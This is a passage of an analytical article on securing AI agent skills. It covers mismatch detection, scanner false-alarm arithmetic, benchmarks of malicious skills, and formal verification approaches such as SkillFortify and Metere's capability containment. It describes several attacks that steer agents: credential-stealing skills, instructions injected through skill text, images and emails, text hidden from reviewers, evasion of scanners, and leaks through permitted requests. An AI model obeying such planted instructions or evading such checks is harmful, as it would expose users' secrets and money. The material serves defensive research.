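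- *A* \ *D* contains the capabilities that the skill uses but does not declare.
- *D* \ *A* contains the capabilities that it declares but does not use.

One malicious skill in Koi's audit posed as a weather tool, read the configuration file that holds the agent's secrets, and sent the contents to an outside address. If such a skill declared only network access, the use of credentials would appear in *A* \ *D*, the set of capabilities it uses but does not declare. Permissions that a skill declares but does not use are usually harmless leftovers from a template.

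The system finds *D* by using ordinary code to read the manifest's fields and a language model to read the descriptions. The model must quote the passage that supports each capability it reports. The system finds *A* by using code analysers to examine the scripts and a model to examine the instructions. It also records chains of operations, because reading a secret, encoding it and sending it are each common in harmless software but suspicious in sequence.

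Wu and colleagues applied this to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace and found at least one mismatch in 80.0 per cent. They sorted 163,754 mismatches by likely cause, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest, and attributed 81.1 per cent to developer oversight and 18.9 per cent to hostile intent. The hostile share was 10 per cent for undeclared file access, 56 per cent for credentials and 96 per cent for instructions that manipulate the agent.

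The same method predicted that 8.8 per cent of the skills were malicious and that 5.0 per cent contained a multi-step attack. Nobody ran the skills, and the human checks of the system did not cover its judgements about intent, so the 8.8 per cent is not comparable with the 0.16 per cent that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed by running skills.

A separate test used 906 skills with known labels. A language model received each skill along with its mismatches and chains, and decided whether the skill was malicious. Fixed rules could overrule a verdict of "safe" when the evidence was serious. In one real case, the model passed a skill containing disguised code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, but the rules caught it.

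| Method | All malicious skills caught (404) | Real malware caught (44) | Harmless skills flagged (502) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Cisco's scanner, rules only | 35% | 39% | 18.1% |
| A single reading by a language model | 69% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Behavioral Integrity Verification | 93% | 64% | 2.2% |

The last two methods used the same model, so the extra detections come from the structured evidence and the overriding rules. But Wu and colleagues generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, following other researchers' published methods. Their system missed 16 of the 44 real ones.

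It would also have trouble with the hostile invoice skill, whose manifest already declares reading files and sending data over the network. Stealing the payroll file requires only those two actions, so *D* and *A* match. The system records that data flows from a file to the network but not which server receives it, so a theft can look the same as an upload to the bank. The model might still notice that an invoice skill has no reason to open the payroll file.

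### False alarms and the base rate

Workloft, a company that runs its own group of agents, tested SkillSpector on everything those agents load. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes the scan, which covered 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files and was run without the language model. The scanner raised 276 high or critical alerts, and the team read them all. None pointed to anything malicious, and 269 were wrong. The other seven accurately described risky choices the company had made deliberately, such as broad agent settings.

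Earlier, Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, found that nearly all the skills SkillSpector recommended against installing at Workloft were official plugins from software vendors. In one, the scanner reported a prompt injection, but the text was only quoting an example to warn the agent about prompt injections.

The team also planted ten malicious skills of its own. Its gate, which blocks any skill with a high or critical finding, stopped nine of them, while SkillSpector's default score would have let four through. But the gate would also block 41 of the 107 harmless items, so at Workloft a person has to review anything it blocks. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* similarly recommends that publishers hold back a skill with high or critical findings until they have fixed them or formally accepted the risk.

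Even a far more accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. Let *b* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of alerts that are correct is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In a marketplace with 100,000 skills, the confirmed rate of 0.16 per cent would mean 160 malicious ones. Behavioral Integrity Verification caught 64 per cent of real malware and flagged 2.2 per cent of harmless skills. At those rates, it would catch 102 malicious skills, miss 58 and flag 2,196 harmless ones, so about 96 per cent of its alerts would be false.

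The same scanner's alerts would be much more reliable in a marketplace under attack. At the time of Koi's first audit, ClawHub had 341 malicious skills and 2,516 others. The scanner would have caught about 217 of the malicious skills and raised about 55 false alarms, so about one alert in five would have been wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested other scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The last column applies each scanner's false positive rate to the marketplace of 100,000.

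| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | False alarms per 100,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 23,400 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 36,600 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 9,600 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2,000 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 100 |

VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, has an advantage in the third column. The harmless skills came from ClawHub, a marketplace that already uses VirusTotal and so had probably removed many of the skills that VirusTotal would have flagged.

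Most of these false positive rates would overwhelm an individual user. A marketplace can handle more false alarms because it reviews each skill once for all users. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions to major platforms rose to more than 500. At a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent, 500 submissions would produce 11 false alarms a day. The reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, so checking these alarms would take one person roughly three to six hours. Cisco's scanner with a language model has a false positive rate of 36.6 per cent, which would require about 46 to 92 hours of review a day.

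*MalSkills* suggests that much lower false-positive rates are possible. Of the 620 skills its scanner flagged, 220 were not malicious. These false positives made up about 0.15 per cent of the whole collection. It was not possible to determine how many malicious skills the scanner missed in that collection.

### Missed attacks

A scanner's detection rate depends heavily on which attacks it is tested on. VirusTotal caught 21.6 per cent of all the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, but 87.9 per cent of the 703 that real attackers had published. For Snyk, the figures were 28.7 and 77.2 per cent. Most of the real skills deliver known malware through a fake requirement, as ClawHavoc did, and both scanners detect that well. VirusTotal caught 99.3 per cent of the real skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly.

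Most of the rest of the benchmark is synthetic. A language model with its safety training removed wrote 3,214 malicious skills to cover a wide range of attacks, and the researchers kept only those that passed an automated check after running in a sandbox. The results on real skills are therefore the better guide to how well a scanner works against the attacks of early 2026. The full benchmark is more useful for judging how well it will work once attackers change their methods, which they have reason to do as marketplaces add scanners. *MalSkills* found malicious skills on all seven marketplaces it examined, including some that already had security checks.

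Attacks written entirely in plain language are harder for rules to catch. Without a model, Cisco's scanner caught 46.9 per cent of the attacks that used malicious code but only 18.7 per cent of those that relied on instructions to the agent. Plain-language attacks also work less reliably. When Guo and colleagues ran their generated skills, 94.5 per cent of the code attacks passed the check, compared with 75.8 per cent of the instruction attacks and 62.5 per cent of those that concealed the instructions.

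VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that some attackers hide text from reviewers. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found that it could evade several skill scanners. An attacker can practise in private on a copy of a free scanner, as with input filters. Unit 42 acknowledges that Behavioral Integrity Verification would not be robust against someone who had read the paper and written a skill's description to confuse the model.

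An author may also change a skill after the marketplace has approved it. Scanners only search for signs of an attack, so a clean result cannot rule one out. SkillFortify, a tool based on formal verification, instead tries to prove that a skill cannot use capabilities it does not declare.

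## The case for proving what a skill can do

According to Cisco's *FAQ* for its skill scanner, a person still needs to review a skill after a clean scan. Supporters of formal verification want a proof that no run of the skill, on any input, can exceed the access declared in its manifest. A user who has this proof and accepts the declared access doesn't need to know whether the author is honest or whether anyone has seen a similar attack before.

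A proof also covers code that a trial run never reaches. A malicious script could check the date and do nothing harmful until Friday, so a marketplace that ran it in a sandbox on Monday would see nothing wrong. An analysis of the script's text would include the Friday code because it covers every path through the program.

Verification could also leave people with fewer decisions to make. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that an agent's software treat every skill as untrusted code and ask a person before each irreversible action, such as sending an email or a payment. Because frequent requests lead to careless approvals, Metere wants skills verified once, before a session starts, so that the software can stop asking about the actions that verification covers.

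### Running a program on summaries

Nobody can run a script on every possible input, and no method can work out exactly what every script will do. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, even whether it will eventually stop. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, gives an approximate answer that errs in a known direction. The analyser runs the program on summaries of values instead of actual values.

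Take a short program that prints copies of a two-page document:

```
copies = ask_user()
if copies < 1:
    copies = 1
if copies > 30:
    copies = 30
pages = copies * 2
```

The user could type any whole number, so the analyser starts with the summary "any whole number". The first test narrows this to "at least 1", and the second narrows it to "from 1 to 30". The multiplication turns this into "from 2 to 60". The analyser has proved in one pass that the program never prints more than 60 pages, whatever the user types.

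The final summary includes 7, although the program can only print an even number of pages, so a rule against printing exactly seven pages would cause a false alarm. But the analysis cannot miss a real violation of such a rule, because the summary includes every number of pages the program can print. An analysis that never misses a behaviour of the kind it models is called sound, even if it sometimes raises false alarms.

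When a program can take either of two branches, the analyser follows both and merges the results. It analyses a loop repeatedly until the summaries stop changing, and widens them if that would take too long. Some code cannot be summarised, such as a command the program assembles from text it has just downloaded. A sound analyser has to assume that such code could do anything.

Engineers already rely on this method where mistakes could be fatal. The analyser Astrée proved that flight software for the Airbus A380 was free of runtime errors, such as division by zero. For skills, the summary can be much simpler than a range of numbers, because it only has to record the most access the code might need.

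### Access levels in SkillFortify

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify divides everything a skill might use into eight types of resource: files, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each type, a skill has one of four levels of access:

none < read < write < admin

Each level includes the ones below it. Admin adds the power to grant or revoke others' access. With four levels for each of eight resources, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible access profiles. One profile stays within another if its level for each resource is no higher than the other's. For example, a skill that reads files and writes to the network exceeds a profile that allows writing files but only reading from the network, because its network level is too high.

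SkillFortify builds one profile from the manifest and another from the skill's contents. It extracts the commands, web addresses, references to environment variables and blocks of code, then applies rules like these:

| What the skill contains | Minimum access that SkillFortify assumes |
|---|---|
| A web address | Network: read |
| A web request that sends or changes data | Network: write |
| A shell command | Shell: write |
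| A reference to an environment variable | Environment: read |
| A file operation | Files: read or write, depending on the operation |
| A call to another skill | Other skills: write |

If several rules apply to the same resource, SkillFortify keeps the highest level. The rules are designed to overestimate access, so a web address in a skill's help text counts as network access even if no code connects to it.

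These rules also make loops easy to handle. A script needs the same level of access whether it sends data once or a thousand times, and no later operation can lower that level. SkillFortify can therefore examine each extracted operation just once, even if it is inside a loop.

It then compares the two profiles and reports a violation for every resource where the skill needs more than it declares. It also searches for known dangerous patterns, as an ordinary scanner does, but the proof does not depend on that search.

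### Checking the invoice skill

The bookkeeper's invoice skill declares that it reads files and writes to the network. Suppose its script contains these lines, where `find_payment` is a function that picks out the payee and the amount:

```
key = os.environ["BANK_KEY"]
text = open("march/invoice-114.txt").read()
requests.post("https://bank.example/payments",
              json=find_payment(text),
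              headers={"Authorization": key})
```

The first line reads the bank login from an environment variable, the second reads an invoice, and the rest sends a payment request. If nothing else in the skill triggers a rule, SkillFortify's comparison looks like this:

| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read | Read | Within the declaration |
| Network | Write | Write | Within the declaration |
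| Environment | None | Read | Violation |
| The other five | None | None | Within the declaration |

The report contains one violation, which would be the same whether the author forgot to declare the access or wanted to collect the firm's passwords.

The author can correct the script by deleting the first line and the `headers` argument and having a proxy outside the skill add the login, as in Microsoft's design for the Azure SRE Agent. The inferred profile then contains read access to files and write access to the network, as the manifest declares, so the check passes. The author could instead add environment access to the manifest. The check would also pass, but the bookkeeper could then see the request and decide whether an invoice skill should have that access.

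### What SkillFortify's theorems state

Write *D*(*r*) for the level that the manifest declares for a resource *r*, and *I*(*r*) for the level that SkillFortify infers. The set of violations is

*V* = {*r* : *I*(*r*) > *D*(*r*)}.

The soundness theorem concerns what happens when the skill runs. If *V* is empty, then in every run of the skill, every access to a resource *r* at a level *ℓ* satisfies

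*ℓ* ≤ *D*(*r*).

SkillFortify's rules give each kind of operation the highest level it could need, so *ℓ* ≤ *I*(*r*). Because there are no violations, *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*). Together these prove that *ℓ* ≤ *D*(*r*).

The first step holds only for operations that SkillFortify has extracted, and Bhardwaj limits the theorem to those operations in the revised version of the paper. The theorem does not cover a command that a script assembles from fragments while running, or anything the model decides to do after reading the skill's instructions. It also concerns access rather than intent, so it does not guarantee that SkillFortify will catch every malicious skill. In Bhardwaj's own tests, SkillFortify caught 250 of 270.

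A second result, static capability confinement, is that if *V* is empty, no operation written anywhere in the skill's code requires more than the declared level for its resource. Bhardwaj proves this by structural induction, first for single operations and then for every way of combining them. Sequences, branches, loops and function calls can repeat or skip operations, but they cannot add new ones. The proof does not assume a sandbox.

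The runtime confinement theorem does need a sandbox, and it makes three assumptions about it:

- The skill has no access except through the capabilities that the sandbox has given it.
- The skill cannot forge a capability.
- The sandbox checks every action against the declared level.

Under these conditions, no action can exceed the manifest, including one that a script assembles while running. Bhardwaj presents this theorem as a specification for future work, because SkillFortify does not yet include such a sandbox. In the same design, a skill that calls another skill can pass on only access that it already has. If the invoice skill used a separate skill to extract text from PDFs, the PDF skill could never get more than file reading and network writing.

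### Attackers and dependencies

Bhardwaj's attacker model adapts one that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983 for cryptographic protocols, in which the attacker controls the whole network. In Bhardwaj's version, the attacker controls how skills reach users. They can intercept, insert, alter or block skill packages, publish skills with false declarations, and tamper with a marketplace's entries, but they cannot forge a signature without the signer's key. Assuming a perfect sandbox, in which no skill can reach a resource without a capability for it, Bhardwaj proves that this attacker can reproduce every observable effect that any other attacker in the formal model could cause. A defence that works against this attacker would therefore work against every other attacker in the model.

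A skill may also depend on other skills, so checking its own folder is not enough. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a study of 1.43 million skills, found that these dependencies are largely implicit, and that risky components can reach skills that never mention them. SkillFortify takes a list of skills, their versions and their dependencies, and turns the choice of what to install into a logical formula. The formula allows at most one version of each skill, requires everything that the chosen versions depend on, excludes known conflicts, and rejects any version that needs more access than the user permits. Bhardwaj's resolution theorem states that every solution to the formula describes an installation that meets these conditions, and that a solution exists whenever such an installation does. SkillFortify then records the chosen versions in a lockfile, along with a hash of each skill's contents,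 which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The installer recalculates the hash to detect any skill that no longer matches.

### Separating scripts from the model's choices

SkillFortify's theorems don't cover the model that uses the skill. Metere's *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) tries to cover both the skill and the model, using a different analysis for each. A script is fixed text in a language with known rules, so an analyser can work out the most it could do. The model's next tool call depends on its training, everything in its context and some randomness, so no analysis of the skill's text can predict it. Metere therefore assumes that the model may request anything, and verifies the software between the model and the tools.

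Metere's capabilities are more specific than SkillFortify's. The basic list has nine kinds, including reading files under a given path, connecting to a given host, starting a program, publishing to a channel and making a payment. It also separates file changes that the agent's software can undo from those it cannot. If the invoice skill declared that it reads files in `march/` and connects to the bank, a script that opened the payroll file in another folder would exceed the declaration.

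Metere wants to prove a property called capability containment. A skill satisfies it in a given session if the skill's manifest declares every capability that appears in the session's trace. The trace lists every tool call the model requests, including those the software refuses, and every effect the scripts produce. The manifest may declare more capabilities than the skill uses, since users can see the excess and question it.

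Metere applies abstract interpretation to the scripts, using patterns to summarize file paths and network addresses. A table lists the effects of each language's library functions. In Python, for instance, `requests.get` connects to an address that matches the pattern of its argument. Functions such as `eval`, which run text as code, get the summary "any effect", so a skill cannot pass if its scripts might use them. The same applies when a script starts another program, unless the analysis also covers that program.

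The theorem for this analysis is that if the summaries of all the scripts contain only effects the manifest declares, then no script can have an undeclared effect on any input. It assumes that the summaries overestimate the scripts' effects, so the table of library functions must be complete.

In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches and summarises web pages. Its manifest declares that it connects to addresses under `example.com` and reads from a cache folder. The analysis finds that the script also writes to the cache, so the skill's author has to either declare the write or change the script. Metere expects catching such mismatches to be the most common practical benefit, because skill authors often update their scripts and forget the manifest.

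### A dispatcher that accepts only declared capabilities

Even if every script passes, the model could still request something else, such as publishing an invoice online. Every tool call goes through the dispatcher, the part of the agent's software that starts the matching program. Metere builds the restriction into the dispatcher's type.

In programming, a type states what kind of value a function accepts. An ordinary type might require a whole number. A refinement type adds a condition, such as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a type checker rejects any program that might pass a value outside that range. If cap(*e*) is the capability that a tool call *e* needs, the dispatcher accepts only

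{*e* : cap(*e*) ∈ *D*}.

Metere's second theorem is that if the dispatcher passes the type checker with this condition, no call that needs an undeclared capability can reach the computer's files, network or other services through the agent's software, whatever the model does. The theorem assumes that the type checker is sound and that no route through the software bypasses the dispatcher. Somebody has to establish the second assumption separately, by inspecting the code or running another analysis.

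An instruction planted in an invoice could still mislead the model, but a request to publish the document would fail because publishing is not among the invoice skill's declared capabilities.

Odersky and colleagues use types in a similar way, with a compiler that tracks the permissions used by an agent's own code. Their types can also limit how long a permission lasts. For example, an agent may get access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to store that access for later use. The compiler also forbids language features that can hide what a value really is, so that the agent can't use them to evade these rules.

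Odersky and colleagues describe types as a lightweight middle ground. A full formal specification of an agent's behaviour could give stronger guarantees, but precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. Type checking also adds no monitoring overhead at runtime.

### Trying every sequence of calls

Metere's third method checks the agent's records rather than its access. It relies on a rule from Metere's companion paper that the effects an observer could detect must match, one for one, the actions the audit log lists as approved and executed. If a file disappears and the log has no record of a deletion, the rule has been broken, even if the skill had permission to delete files.

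Bounded model checking looks for violations in every possible session up to a chosen length. Suppose the invoice skill declares two capabilities, reading files and connecting to the bank. At each step, the model can request the first, the second or something undeclared. All undeclared requests count as one possibility because the dispatcher treats them alike. With three possibilities at each of eight steps, there are

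3⁸ = 6,561

sequences. In general, a skill with |*D*| declared capabilities has (|*D*| + 1)ᴷ sequences of *K* calls. Shorter sessions need no separate search, because each one is the beginning of a longer sequence.

For one of the 6,561 sequences, the model might read an invoice, connect to the bank and then try to publish something. The log should contain two approved actions and one refusal, and the refused request should have no effect. The checker works through each sequence in this way and looks for three kinds of mismatch:

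- an action that ran without a record
- an action that ran although the software had refused it
- an approval that the log does not contain

Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences, which is roughly the most that Metere considers feasible to search completely. Metere expects a typical limit of about 100 calls, which would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences even with only two capabilities. For sessions that long, Metere proposes an SMT solver, like the one in Progent, which can rule out large groups of sequences at once.

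The theorem for this method states that if the search finds no violation up to *K* calls, no session of *K* calls or fewer breaks the matching rule. The theorem assumes that the formal description of a session accurately represents the software.

### The composition theorem

The three methods are meant to work together. The dispatcher handles the model's requests, which the script analysis cannot predict, but it cannot control what a script does once started, so the script analysis has to cover the script's behavior. The search covers short sessions, and in longer ones the agent's software applies the matching rule at runtime.

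That last check depends on a buffer, where the software holds reversible changes in memory until it makes them permanent or discards them. Each time it empties the buffer, it compares the effects with the log. Metere sets the length of the search to the largest number of calls that can occur between two such checks.

The composition theorem has four conditions:

1. The analysis of every script reports only declared effects.
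2. The dispatcher passes the type checker with the restriction to declared capabilities.
3. The search finds no violation of the matching rule up to its chosen length.
4. The agent's software applies the matching rule every time it empties the buffer.

If all four hold, the theorem states that the skill satisfies capability containment in every session that the software admits.

The theorem assumes that the agent's software is correct. Metere acknowledges that Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, is stronger in this respect because its developers have formally verified the program that evaluates its policies. Metere also names three problems the theorem does not solve: the model may reveal a secret in an ordinary message, conditions may change between an approval and the action, and someone may trick or pressure a person into approving a request.

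### Proofs that the user's software rechecks

A stranger who publishes a skill can claim to have verified it, but the bookkeeper has no reason to believe the claim. In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code as a solution for ordinary software. The author supplies a proof of safety along with the program, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

Metere's version adds four files to the skill's folder:

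- the effects that the analyser found in each script, with the analyser's name and version
- the type checker's result for the dispatcher
- the search problem and the solver's result
- a signed statement that ties the other three files to the manifest

When the agent's software starts, it verifies the signatures and confirms that the signer is authorised to certify skills at this level. It then repeats the script analysis, the dispatcher type check and the search, using the author's results only for comparison. If someone has added a network connection to a script since the signing, the new analysis will differ from the one in the folder and the skill will not qualify.

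A skill that passes receives the highest of four verification levels:

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions within the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person must approve each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | The software approves and records them |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a series of simulated attacks | The same, with regular checks of effects against the log |
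| Formal | A machine-checkable proof of capability containment | The same as for "tested" |

At the second level, the software already stops asking about declared actions, and the user relies on the signer's professional reputation. At the top level, the user's own software can check the declaration. Metere expects most skills to stay at "tested" and thinks the extra work is worthwhile mainly for skills with powerful capabilities, such as making payments, restructuring databases or starting programs.

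The user still has to trust the analyser, the type checker and the solver, which have bugs too. The folder records which versions the author used, so an organisation can audit them once or replace them with verified equivalents. Metere has released an implementation that produces and rechecks these files, though by default it uses simpler substitutes for the heavier tools.

### A proof for every action

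Even if a skill is proven to stay within its permissions, the agent can still misuse those permissions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to individual tool calls. The user and the agent's provider agree on a contract in a formal language, with conditions that must always hold. Before each call, the agent must prove that the call will keep those conditions true.

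The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock, which is its only route to the tools the contract covers. For each call, the Airlock works out what must be proved, based on the contract, a description of what the tools can do and the information available to the agent. The agent supplies a proof in Lean. If a small checker accepts the proof, the call runs. Otherwise the call does not run, and the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

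In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a model that both sides chose in advance. The session includes these attempts:

| What the agent tries | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Book a hotel that pays the agency commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no qualifying rating |
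| Obtain a rating for that hotel, then ask again for a better one | The rating is 5, and the second request returns the same result |
| Book another hotel, rated 8, for €900 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Rejected, because the recipient is not the consulate |
| Claim the €300 fee before the visa arrives | Rejected, because the work is incomplete |

In each rejected case, the agent would have to prove a false statement, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock therefore does not have to detect the agency's conflict of interest or the injected instruction in the email.

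Ciliberto and colleagues argue that this leaves the agent more freedom than a list of permitted calls. The travel contract sets a total budget without limiting any single payment. After the €900 booking, the agent may divide the remaining €1,100 in any way, provided it can prove each time that the total, including fees, stays within €2,000. The bookkeeper's firm could use a similar contract to stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, which the earlier policy on single payments could not do.

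The main theorem states that the contract's conditions hold throughout execution for every agent, including malicious ones, and every sequence of requests and proofs. It assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly. For the guarantee to hold in the outside world, the descriptions of the tools must also be accurate. The contract must express what the parties want, because the Airlock will strictly enforce even a badly written condition.

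Requiring a proof for every action would once have taken far too much work, because experts had to write specifications and proofs by hand. Ciliberto and colleagues think AI is removing this obstacle, since language models can now do much of that work. Finding a proof may still take a long search, but the agent does that, and the trusted software only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier.

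## How much the proofs about skills cover

The proofs show only that a skill stays within the access it declares, but a user who sees "formally verified" beside a skill will probably think it is safe to install. The bookkeeper's invoice skill declares that it reads files and writes to the network, which is all the access it would need to pay a thief. The table compares three versions of its script under SkillFortify's access levels and under Metere's more specific capabilities, which could limit the skill to the `march/` folder and the bank.

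| What the script does | SkillFortify's levels | Metere's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invoices and pays the right suppliers | Pass | Pass |
| Reads the invoices and pays an attacker's account through the bank | Pass | Pass |
| Reads the payroll file and uploads it to a stranger's server | Pass | Fail |

More specific capabilities stop the third script but not the second, because a capability that permits payments can't express which payee is correct.

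SkillFortify itself uses the label "formally verified" even more loosely. Bhardwaj gives each skill a trust score, by default a weighted average of four ratings from 0 to 1: the author's identity (30 per cent), the results of the analysis (30 per cent), popularity (20 per cent) and security record (20 per cent). A skill without dependencies gets the label if it scores at least 0.75. Bhardwaj says this level requires a pass in the static analysis, but the formula doesn't enforce that, because a skill with perfect ratings for identity, popularity and security record needs only about 0.17 for the analysis. The score also decays when the author stops publishing updates. Even a skill with perfect ratings loses the label after 29 days without an update, although a proof about unchanged code does not expire.

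### SkillFortify's test results

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 program-generated skills, half of them malicious. The set contained equal numbers of Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and configuration files for MCP servers. Each malicious skill contained one attack, and the attacks were of 13 kinds. SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.6 per cent) and flagged none of the harmless ones.

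It did worst on attacks that depend on a skill's name. It caught four of eight typosquatting cases, where the name imitates a popular skill's. It caught none of eight dependency confusion cases, where an attacker publishes a skill under the same name as a company's private skill so that the installer fetches the attacker's version. The contents of a skill's folder don't reveal either attack, so a tool would need a list of legitimate names to compare against.

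Pattern matching alone found all 250. Bhardwaj had added a rule that looked for encoded data together with an outside network address, to catch attacks that no single pattern would match. The rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that a pattern had already caught. Bhardwaj reports this as a failed experiment and adds that the formal analysis produced no extra detections either. The 92.6 per cent therefore measures the performance of an ordinary pattern scanner and is not evidence for or against the proof.

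The result is also flattering because Bhardwaj derived both the patterns and the test attacks largely from the same two sources, ClawHavoc and the malicious tool collection MalTool. The test therefore mostly shows that the patterns match the attacks they were based on.

The paper attributes the absence of false positives to the soundness theorem in one passage, but correctly states in three others that the theorem does not imply this. The theorem limits only what the analysis can miss, and a sound analysis tends to raise more false alarms. SkillFortify would flag a harmless skill that has a web address in its help text but declares no network access. No such case arose because Bhardwaj designed the harmless skills to use only what they declared, without unnecessary network access or extra programs. Real skills are messier, as Workloft found when another scanner recommended against installing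 official plugins from software vendors.

The labels on generated skills are certain because the generator planted each attack, and with one attack per skill it is easy to see which kinds a tool misses. Other researchers can also recreate the same 540 skills to check the results. In March 2026, *Context Matters* noted that the field had no reliable labelled collection of malicious skills, which helps explain why Bhardwaj generated one. But a benchmark generated by a tool's developer can't show how the tool will perform on skills the developer did not design.

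*MaliciousSkillBench* (August 2026) provides a better test. It reports how many of 4,983 malicious skills SkillFortify caught, by type of attack. The two studies' categories only roughly correspond.

| Type of attack | Caught in Bhardwaj's test | Caught in *MaliciousSkillBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 100% | 59.6% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 100% | 66.9% |
| Disguising code | 96.2% | 70.6% |
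| Sending data out | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| Stealing credentials | 96.7% | 81.5% |

SkillFortify caught only 25.8 per cent of attacks that manipulate the agent's output. It still did much better than Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector at the settings tested. Bhardwaj had suggested treating 92.6 per cent as a lower bound for attacks that a skill's contents reveal, but these results make that hard to defend.

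Some attacks are in files that these tools don't analyse. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put harmful instructions into the teaching images of 36 skills and ran five scanners on them, including SkillFortify. No scanner flagged more than 11.1 per cent of the skills, and most alerts were about material that was also in the clean versions. An agent that can read images receives those instructions, but SkillFortify doesn't analyse them, so its proof doesn't cover them.

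### From the theorem to the program

SkillFortify's guarantee covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts from a skill, so it does not apply to an address that a script reads from a settings file. The theorem would still be true for a program that extracted nothing and approved every skill, and there is no proof that SkillFortify's extraction is complete.

A second problem is that the published rules can miss file and network access by shell commands. Suppose a skill's only command is `git push`, which uploads a project's saved changes to a server. The rules treat any shell command as write access to the shell. This one contains no web address and names no file operation, so the inferred levels for files and the network stay at "none". The skill would pass if it declared only shell access, even though its command reads files and sends them over the network.

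The proof does not cover this because it checks each type of resource separately. For a shell command, it confirms that "write" is a high enough level for the shell, but it does not check what the command can then do to the other seven resources. Bhardwaj concludes that a skill that passes cannot send out data without authorisation, at least within the model, but this conclusion does not carry over to real commands.

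The rule could instead assume that a command may do anything, as Metere's design does for any program that the analysis doesn't cover. That would be sound, but every skill that runs commands would have to declare access to everything, and 23 per cent of the skills in ESET's survey run commands. Until someone finds a more precise rule, users should read "shell: write" as permission to do whatever their account can do.

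The comparison also requires a skill to declare its capabilities, and the standard manifest has no field for that. SkillFortify's violation check, which is the part the theorem covers, therefore does not apply to an ordinary skill in today's format.

### Gaps in Metere's argument

Metere's design handles outside programs more carefully, but its main theorem is false as stated. Suppose the model sends a request to publish an invoice, which the skill's manifest does not allow. The dispatcher refuses the request, but the session still violates capability containment, because Metere defines that property to cover every request in the session's trace, including refused ones. The proof shows only that undeclared calls never reach the computer's files or network, but Metere concludes from this that they never appear in the trace.

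A simple repair would be to count only actions that run in the definition. This would close the gap and still give the user the protection that matters. A refused request would remain in the log as a warning that something had misled the model.

A more serious error concerns leaks. Metere claims that even a fully compromised model can leak at most

log₂(|*D*| + 1)

bits of information per tool call, where |*D*| is the number of declared capabilities. The reasoning is that the dispatcher turns each request into one of |*D*| capability labels or a refusal, and a choice among |*D*| + 1 options conveys at most that many bits. For a skill with two capabilities, the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

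A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so by this reasoning the model would need at least 34 calls to leak one. But it could put the whole number in the text of a single permitted web request. The formula counts the labels but leaves out the arguments, which can contain an entire file. Metere suggests that summarising the arguments could tighten the limit further, but there is no limit unless the arguments are restricted in some way.

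The third gap is between the paper and the released program. In the paper's worked example, an SMT solver searches sessions of up to 100 calls in a few seconds. The released program does not include a solver by default and instead tries every sequence in turn, which Metere considers practical for only about eight calls. With two capabilities and 100 calls, a computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 10³¹ years. An organisation could add a solver, or have the agent's software compare its effects with the log after every eight calls.

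The default script analysis is also weaker than the theory requires. The theorem about scripts assumes an analyser that never underestimates their effects, but the released program searches their text for patterns. It handles an obvious `eval` as the theory requires, but a text search cannot in general recognise a function whose name the script assembles while running. With the default tools, the "formal" level therefore depends partly on the same pattern matching as an ordinary scanner.

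Metere is open about much of what the method leaves out. Besides errors in the agent's own software, secrets in ordinary messages, changes between approval and action, and people tricked into approving requests, the paper excludes:

- leaks through side channels, such as the timing of the agent's actions

- excessive use of computing resources
- poisoned training data and theft of the model itself
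- false information that the agent produces while using only permitted actions

An insider can also publish a malicious skill that declares all the access it needs. Metere counts this risk as reduced but not removed, because the signed manifest would be evidence against the skill's author.

### Skills that are harmful only together

Suppose the bookkeeper installs one skill that reads files and another that posts messages to a website. The model could take salaries from the first skill's output and put them in a message sent by the second, without either skill violating its manifest.

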